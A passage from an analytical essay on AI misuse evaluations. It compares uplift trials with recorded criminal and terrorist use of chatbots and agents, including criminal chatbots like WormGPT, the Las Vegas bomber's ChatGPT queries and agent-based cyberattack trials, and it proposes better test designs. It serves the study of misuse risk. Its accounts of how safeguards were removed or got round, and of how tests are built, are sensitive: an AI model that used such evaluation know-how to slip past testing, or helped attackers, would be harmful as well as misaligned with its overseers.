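| False identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Defrauding banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Monthly mentions rose roughly twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, but from a very low base. Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI now "saturates" the communities where people build up knowledge, but this seems overstated because the mentions make up only 1 percent of the content.

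The count is also rough. The researchers searched for 32 expressions, mostly product names and technical terms, so they would have missed someone who wrote only that "AI" had drafted a letter. A person can also mention ChatGPT without using it for fraud, or use it every day without mentioning it.

The differences between stages are more informative than the totals. Posts in the laundering community drew more replies than those in any other community, with a median of four, which may mean that people there had complicated problems to solve. Yet they hardly mentioned AI, and Google DeepMind's cyber challenges didn't cover laundering.

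Few fraudsters seem to do everything themselves. Almost 72 percent of the 50,761 accounts took part in only one stage, and just 89 were active in all three of the last stages and at least one earlier stage. A person can have several accounts, so there may be more generalists than these figures suggest. But someone who can buy stolen data from one person and a false document from another doesn't need a model that can carry out a whole crime, and might just want help with the part they do themselves.

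### Chatbots made for criminals

A beginner could in theory avoid safeguards by paying for a chatbot designed for crime. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, is the best-known example. These services attracted a lot of press coverage, and some sellers promised that anyone could use them to break the law from home.

The forum posts that Hughes, Collier and Thomas read were much less enthusiastic. People mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Those who had tried the services often reported that they couldn't produce working code without a lot of expert guidance. The apparent developers of one product later admitted that it was little more than ChatGPT without restrictions and complained that the media had exaggerated its importance.

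Earlier research also suggests that the services were less varied than advertised. According to the Cambridge study, Lin and colleagues examined 212 such services in 2023 and traced them to only eight underlying models. They got the services to write malicious code and phishing messages, and tested the messages on people recruited online. Models and safeguards have changed so much since then that the results are a poor guide to what a buyer would get today.

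By 2025, criminals were talking more about mainstream models. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette studied 163 threads from 21 forums in the first seven months of that year, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. The threads included advertisements for criminal chatbots and discussions of how to repurpose ordinary ones, but the researchers found very little successful use of the criminal products. The 1,661 contributors wrote an average of 1.4 messages each, so the threads can't show whether individual users became more capable over time.

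A low-resource attacker who buys one of these services may therefore get an older or weaker model than the free one he was trying to replace. Testers who remove a frontier model's safeguards give their simulated attacker a considerably better model than that.

### Lone attackers

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was almost undamaged. The local sheriff thought Livelsberger had probably planned something more destructive.

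Police found that the Las Vegas Cybertruck bomber had questioned ChatGPT five days before the attack, the day before he rented the vehicle, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he asked about explosives, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself. The questions took about an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. He used the model much as anyone else would, with no sign of agents or custom software.

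People disagreed about how much ChatGPT had helped him. The sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first case he knew of in the United States of ChatGPT helping someone build a device (MPR News, 2025). Tom's Hardware described some of the answers as crucial. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had only given him information that was already public and had warned him against illegal activity (Scripps News).

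Both accounts could be true, because public information can still be crucial to someone who doesn't have it. Uplift depends on whether he would have found the information without AI, and a search engine might well have been enough. He was also a US Army special forces soldier who had served twice in Afghanistan, so he probably knew more about weapons than most civilians. Like Zhang's graduate researcher, he seems to have had some knowledge of the field and used AI as an ordinary person would.

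ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, counted at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America between the start of 2025 and October 2026. In one case, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in the potential planning, but they have kept the details confidential, so nobody outside the case can judge what the model contributed.

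In November 2026, a court heard that AI had encouraged Charles Thomson, who had made an explosive device. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) describes him as a "doomsday prepper" and reports that a police raid on his apartment led to the evacuation of 80 properties. Encouragement differs from technical advice, so a model could fail every question in a capability test and still persuade someone to continue with a plan he might have dropped.

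ICCT's count of eleven plots in less than two years is small, but it is hard to interpret. ICCT looked for plots in which people had used AI, so the count doesn't show what share of all attackers use it or how many of the plots depended on it. As chatbots become more widely used, more attackers will use them too, even if the chatbots make no difference to their plots. Investigators are also more likely to find such use when they can open a suspect's phone or laptop.

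### A terrorist group that trained its members

Violent groups can overcome some of the problems an isolated beginner has. The researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province, according to the blog dexteringram. The former members described using ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek to plan attacks and solve problems with weapons. ADF Magazine reports that the groups had specialized units for AI and trained members to use it.

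In one case, a faction used AI to work out how fighters could jump over trenches on motorcycles, imitating a scene from a movie. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder. An AI company probably would not include this task in a test or count the result as a success, but the group evidently considered the deaths acceptable.

These accounts come from former members, who may misremember or exaggerate how much the AI contributed. Juelich describes the groups' use of AI as conventional, although some former members said their group had once considered weapons that could kill large numbers of people. But the interviews suggest that attackers who type questions into a chatbot aren't always weak. Here, an organization provided the training, equipment and people that a lone user would lack.

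### What beginners do when nobody assigns them a task

Uplift trials usually compare people who use a model with people who use only the internet. The forums show that many real beginners can also get a finished tool from someone more skilled, which can change how much the model helps them. Suppose that 5 percent of beginners can get an attack working after searching the web, 15 percent with a model, and 30 percent with a script they bought for $20. A trial that compared the first two groups would find that the model tripled the success rate. But beginners who would otherwise have bought the script would be half as likely to succeed with the model.

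The comparison might have a different result for biological weapons, where there may be no ready-made option to buy. It could also change quickly for computer intrusion if sellers start to offer scripts that include a capable agent. A trial could test this by giving one group the tools that people trade on forums, though the researchers would have to isolate the experiment from real networks.

Beginners on the forums also choose their own goals and can drop them. Many wanted easy money and moved toward schemes that seemed to offer it. Company reports don't cover people who considered using AI but decided it would be easier to use a script, ask a friend or commit a different crime.

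Few beginners stay for long, either. On Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues found that 91 percent of accounts were active in only one or two stages. These accounts had a median of two posts or comments, and typically less than a day passed between their first and last. Some of these people may have continued under another name or only read what others wrote. By contrast, the paid novices in Active Site's laboratory came to nearly every session.

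## Whether a test result carries over to a different attacker

The novices in Active Site's laboratory had a wage, a schedule and a stocked bench. Most people who visit a fraud forum have none of these, so we may not learn much about them from the novices' results. Researchers call this a problem of external validity, which is how far a result holds beyond the people and settings studied. Randomly assigning students to groups doesn't make them more like criminals, so it doesn't solve this problem.

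*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats external validity as a question of whether findings hold for other people, settings, treatments (here, the AI system and whatever surrounds it) and outcomes. Each study should therefore state which users, tasks and systems its findings cover, and what further evidence would extend them. Testers who skip this step and assume that results from people like themselves apply to attackers risk mirror-imaging, which means assuming that others think and act as they do, even if they ran the trial perfectly.

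### What people who run trials find difficult

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. Six were about biology, and seven looked at worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may not reflect how companies run their own trials.

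The most basic difficulty is that researchers can't recruit real attackers. They have to use students, professionals or specialists as stand-ins, and these people have different motives and constraints. Even law-abiding people can be too expensive to recruit. One interviewee who studied AI in legal work used law students because practicing lawyers charged too much for their time.

Skill with AI is a subtler problem because it changes. The interviewee from an AI company thought that someone who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning. If so, a trial of the same people with the same model could give different results six months apart. Another interviewee complained that researchers often confuse how well people use a model now with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. Trials measure current skill, but a safety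 decision may depend on the later skill.

The comparison group changes too. Suppose four successive models let 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent of novices finish a task. Researchers who compare each model only with the one before will find an uplift of 5 points every time, and may never notice that success has risen by 15 points overall. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. This risk is a good reason to report results against a fixed reference point as well as against current tools.

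The interviewees suggested handling uneven AI skill by measuring it at recruitment, balancing it between the groups, giving everyone introductory training, or adjusting for it in the analysis. The choice affects how well the result carries over to other users. Training brings participants to a similar level, which makes a trial tidier but leaves less variation in skill to learn from. If researchers recruit widely and record each person's skill, they can later ask how the result would change for a less skilled user.

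### Getting less from a model than it can do alone

A test result could change a lot with a different attacker. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some used one of three AI models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

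When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

Two problems limited how much the models helped people. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, partly because people described the scenario badly. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information. Second, even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. They had to pick it out from other suggestions, and only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct.

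The attacker using a chat window would face both difficulties. But the models in this study date from 2024, and the participants were describing imaginary symptoms and had little at stake. A determined attacker with a current model might have less trouble with them.

Experts working with AI can do worse than the AI alone. Bean and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this among radiologists and physicians. An expert attacker might therefore also fall short of what an automated test suggests.

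In the computer-based biology trial, models also usually did better alone than with a novice, but there were exceptions. On a test about human pathogens, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models scored 41 percent, about the same as the average model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 28 percent, while the best model alone scored 21 percent. A few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted online, which may have raised the novices' score.

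Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring makes sense when the model is usually right and the user usually isn't, but it would be a poor strategy on a task where the model often makes mistakes.

These results also make it harder to predict uplift without running a human trial for each model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula for estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on automated tests, so that researchers could save human trials for spot checks. But when Bean and colleagues compared models' scores on medical exam questions with the results of people using those models, they found little correlation. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a topic while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. Simulated users didn't work well as a replacement for human participants either, because they did better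 than real people and their results varied in different ways.

### When an agent does the work

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a trial that represents low-resource attackers better than the one with experienced penetration testers. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants represented lower-skilled attackers between September 2025 and January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) write in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that people in RAND's earlier uplift research generally struggled even with AI. The uplift was not statistically significant, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges.

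Sperisen and colleagues then compared people with the AI agents of April 2026 and concluded that agents make offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. An agent's score carries over to a novice only if the novice can start the agent, give it a target and leave it to work. This is more plausible for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can inspect a network for itself, so it depends less on the novice's description. It can also often check whether an attack worked, which leaves the novice less to judge, although in a laboratory a person still has to look at the cells. Describing the problem and judging the result were the two points at which people lost the models' help in the medical study.

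Attackers can also make up for some lack of skill by spending more money. UK AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Using a newer model helped even more. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, while the newest completed 9.8.

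Results from hacking competitions suggest that skill still matters when people use AI agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) covers a three-day contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used agents. Experienced teams gained a good deal from agents, but less-skilled teams had weaker results. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 finishers in another 2026 contest used agents, while most of the teams that needed help didn't. Both contests were run by Hack The Box, which trains people in cybersecurity and so has an interest in human skill being valued. Teams also chose whether to use an agent, so other differences between them may explain part of the results.

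### Adjusting a result for a different mix of attackers

If uplift depends on who is using the model, researchers can estimate it separately for each type of user and weight each estimate by how common that type is among attackers:

expected uplift among attackers = Σ<sub>g</sub> (uplift for type g) × (type g's share of attackers)

Suppose a trial finds an uplift of 20 percentage points for people who are skilled with AI and 4 points for people who aren't. If 80 percent of attackers are skilled, the expected uplift is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 4 = 16.8 points. If only 20 percent are skilled, it is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 points. A company that tested only skilled users would report 20 points, which is fairly close to the first figure but almost three times the second.

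The formula works for differences but not for ratios. Suppose the model raises skilled users' success rate from 40 to 60 percent and unskilled users' from 1 to 5 percent, so the ratios are 1.5 and 5. If 20 percent of attackers are skilled, averaging the ratios gives 4.3. But the attackers' overall success rate rises only from 8.8 to 16 percent, a ratio of about 1.8. Researchers who want a ratio should average the success rates with and without the model before dividing.

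This adjustment is valid only under fairly demanding conditions. Skilled attackers have to gain as much from the model as skilled participants do, which may not be true if the attackers are more determined or more afraid of a company reading their conversations. The task, the model and the alternatives to the model also have to be similar in the test and in the attack.

The trial also has to include every type of attacker. Almost nobody in Active Site's trial could build a scaffold, and weighting can't produce results for people who weren't in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case or of what people could do with additional tools.

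Finally, researchers need to know what share of attackers belongs to each type, and records of misuse are a poor guide. Company reports may overrepresent people who use agents, and criminal forums may overrepresent struggling beginners. A better model could also change these shares by attracting people who wouldn't otherwise have attempted an attack.

Researchers who don't know what share of attackers are skilled can still give a range for the average uplift, which in the example is 4 to 20 points. A company needs to find out the share only if it would choose different safeguards at 4 points than at 20.

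### Many weak attackers or one strong one

Even a correct average can be the wrong measure of risk, because one attacker can pose more risk than many weaker ones combined. If 100 attackers each have a 0.1 percent chance of success and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5 percent. A single attacker with a 20 percent chance is about twice as likely to succeed, and it would take about 223 of the weaker attackers to match that chance.

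A small uplift can matter a great deal when there are many attackers. If a model raises each weak attacker's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one of 100 such attackers succeeds rises from 9.5 to 39 percent. A trial would need about 3,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that average uplift of 0.4 percentage points. Active Site's trial had fewer than 80 in each group.

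These figures are correct only if the attempts are independent. If all the attackers rely on the same model and a new filter stops it from helping, they may all fail. In the extreme case where they either all succeed or all fail, a hundred attackers are no more likely to produce a success than one.

### Should testers worry more about novices or experts?

The main argument for concentrating on novices is their number. If people who want to kill on a large scale are equally rare in every profession, far more of them will be outside biology than in it. Novices also lack the knowledge that a model can most easily provide.

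Past attacks are one reason to test models with experts. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense researcher had mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. Experts can also recognize a good answer, so they may benefit from a new model well before novices do. If testers wait for novices to succeed, experts using the model may already have been dangerous for some time.

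Sandberg and Nelson compared powerful and weak actors mathematically in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). In their model, an attack takes several independent steps, powerful actors are more likely to complete each one, and weak actors are far more numerous. They found that if a biological attack did occur, a powerful actor would probably be responsible. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

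A simplified example shows why. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a novice has a 50 percent chance at each while an expert has 85 percent. The novice's overall chance is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1 percent, and the expert's is 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 20 percent. These are the chances used above, so one expert is a bigger threat than 100 novices. Now suppose a model reliably completes six of the steps. The expert's chance rises to 52 percent and each novice's to about 6 percent, so at least one of 100 novices would almost certainly succeed.

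Whether novices are a bigger concern than experts therefore depends partly on how many steps novices still have to do themselves. Agents can already carry out many steps of a computer intrusion, so the case for worrying about novices is stronger there. In biology, most of Active Site's novices failed at steps that a model couldn't do for them, so for now the case for worrying about experts seems stronger. That case could weaken if laboratories become more automated. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents add to both concerns, because they let more people do some biological design work and let experts try far more designs.

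In an article quoted in almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that the field is "overly focused" on one kind of novice, the lone terrorist with a virus, and pays too little attention to states and terrorist groups. Their point is about organization as much as expertise. The Boko Haram factions that trained their members to use chatbots are an example of such organization.

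Novices are easier to study than experts. METR (2026) published an account by one of the laboratory trial's authors, who points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Such research also needs closer supervision because the results themselves could be dangerous. Testers may therefore learn most about the attackers who are easiest to imitate in a trial, whether or not they are the most dangerous.

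### Trials beside recorded misuse

The table compares the human trials with recorded misuse on the six points used earlier. "Overstates" means that a difference probably makes attackers in the record look more dangerous than they are, and "understates" means that it probably makes them look less dangerous.

| Point of comparison | In the trials | In recorded misuse | Likely effect on estimated risk |
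|---|---|---|---|
| The person: persistence | Paid novices came to almost every session | Most accounts on a fraud forum were active only briefly | Overstates |
| The person: expertise | Laboratory trials used novices | Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists | Understates |
| Access to models | The largest laboratory trial removed the safety filters | Many people used public models with safeguards | Overstates |
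| Skill and setup: biology and violence | Novices typed questions into a browser | The Las Vegas bomber did much the same | Neither |
| Skill and setup: computer intrusion | Each tester had one ready-made agent | Some intruders ran teams of agents | Understates |
| Time and resources: equipment | Researchers supplied the laboratory | A lone attacker would have to find one | Overstates |
| Time and resources: time and help | Participants had fixed hours and usually no outside help | Some campaigns lasted weeks, and criminals helped one another | Understates |
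| Task and goal | Researchers assigned the task | Attackers chose whatever looked easiest | Understates |
| Measure of success | Participants had to meet a technical standard | Attackers wanted money, data or attention | Neither |

A test can understate or overstate an attacker's chance of success if the attacker measures success differently. A crude device might still cause panic, while someone who finds a weakness in a network may never make any money from it.

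Some differences matter much more than others, so counting the rows doesn't show that the errors cancel out. For a lone amateur in biology, the supplied laboratory is probably the most important difference, because even the few people who finished the core tasks hadn't shown that they could do the work on their own. For a capable network intruder, the limits on time and agents probably matter more, so the penetration-testing trial may well understate the danger.

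Some differences between the test and a real attack, like the supplied laboratory, help people whether or not they have a model, so they may distort estimates of uplift less than estimates of overall risk.

### Changing the tests

Committing to an attacker profile before testing is the improvement that takes the least effort. It requires some staff time and stops a company from deciding afterwards which attacker its results were about. Anthropic already does something similar when it sorts its automated biology tests by threat model, as in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. But the chosen attacker may still be unrealistic, and publishing a detailed profile could reveal which attackers a company isn't testing for. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep study plans in a secure registry, where independent reviewers could check them before testing begins. The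 same registry could hold attacker profiles.

Companies could also test at several levels of elicitation, such as an ordinary chat window, a ready-made agent and their best custom scaffold. Computing costs would rise with each level, but the simpler ones should be fairly cheap. UK AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests so that it can compare them, but allows up to 100 million in its simulated attacks. It acknowledges that testing with the lower limit and a simple scaffold understates what the models can do.

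Testing at the chat-window level is harder than it sounds because it needs people to type the prompts. Simulated users would be cheap, but the medical study suggests that they would make the model look more useful than it is to real people. At the other extreme, the best scaffold may be a working attack tool, so testers have to secure it and keep it away from real networks, and they probably shouldn't publish it.

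Recruiting participants with varied AI skill would provide the separate estimates that the weighting formula needs. This would mainly require more participants. To detect a difference in uplift between skilled and unskilled users, a trial needs about four times as many people as it would to detect an overall uplift of the same size. For a trial like Active Site's, that means roughly 600 people. That trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's figures for two leading biology tests, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. According to METR's account, finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

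Experts differ more from one another, so researchers could have each person do one task with the model and a similar one without it. Each participant then serves as their own comparison, so the trial needs fewer people. But the tasks have to be equally difficult, and half of the participants should start with the model in case they learn something from the first task. Participants also keep what they learn, which is an ethical problem. Researchers can use harmless materials and screen volunteers, but they shouldn't train people in the most dangerous steps just to make a trial more realistic.

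If tasks were drawn from real incidents, testers would be less likely to choose goals that suit their own way of working. One practitioner Paskov and colleagues interviewed, who was running a cybersecurity study, doubted whether anyone would care about the uplift if the tasks weren't realistic. To build these tasks, researchers would need details that AI companies and victims often keep private, and someone would have to remove personal data and anything that could help to repeat the attack. The tasks would also leave out methods that attackers haven't tried yet or that nobody noticed.

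In biology, researchers have to test safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on one safe task predict results on similar safe tasks, and propose that the first set of results should explain at least a quarter of the variation in the others. That is a modest requirement, and nobody can ethically check whether the results also predict performance on the dangerous task.

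A different approach would study actual users. Companies often release products in stages, with some customers getting a model before others, and one interviewee suggested making use of this. If a company chose the early customers at random, it could compare the misuse it detected in the two groups without recruiting stand-ins for attackers. This would add little to the cost of a release already planned to be gradual. But serious misuse is rare and often hidden, so the comparison might reveal only common crimes such as fraud. A company also couldn't justify releasing a model it believed to be dangerous just to see how people used it, so the method suits only models it already considers safe enough to release.
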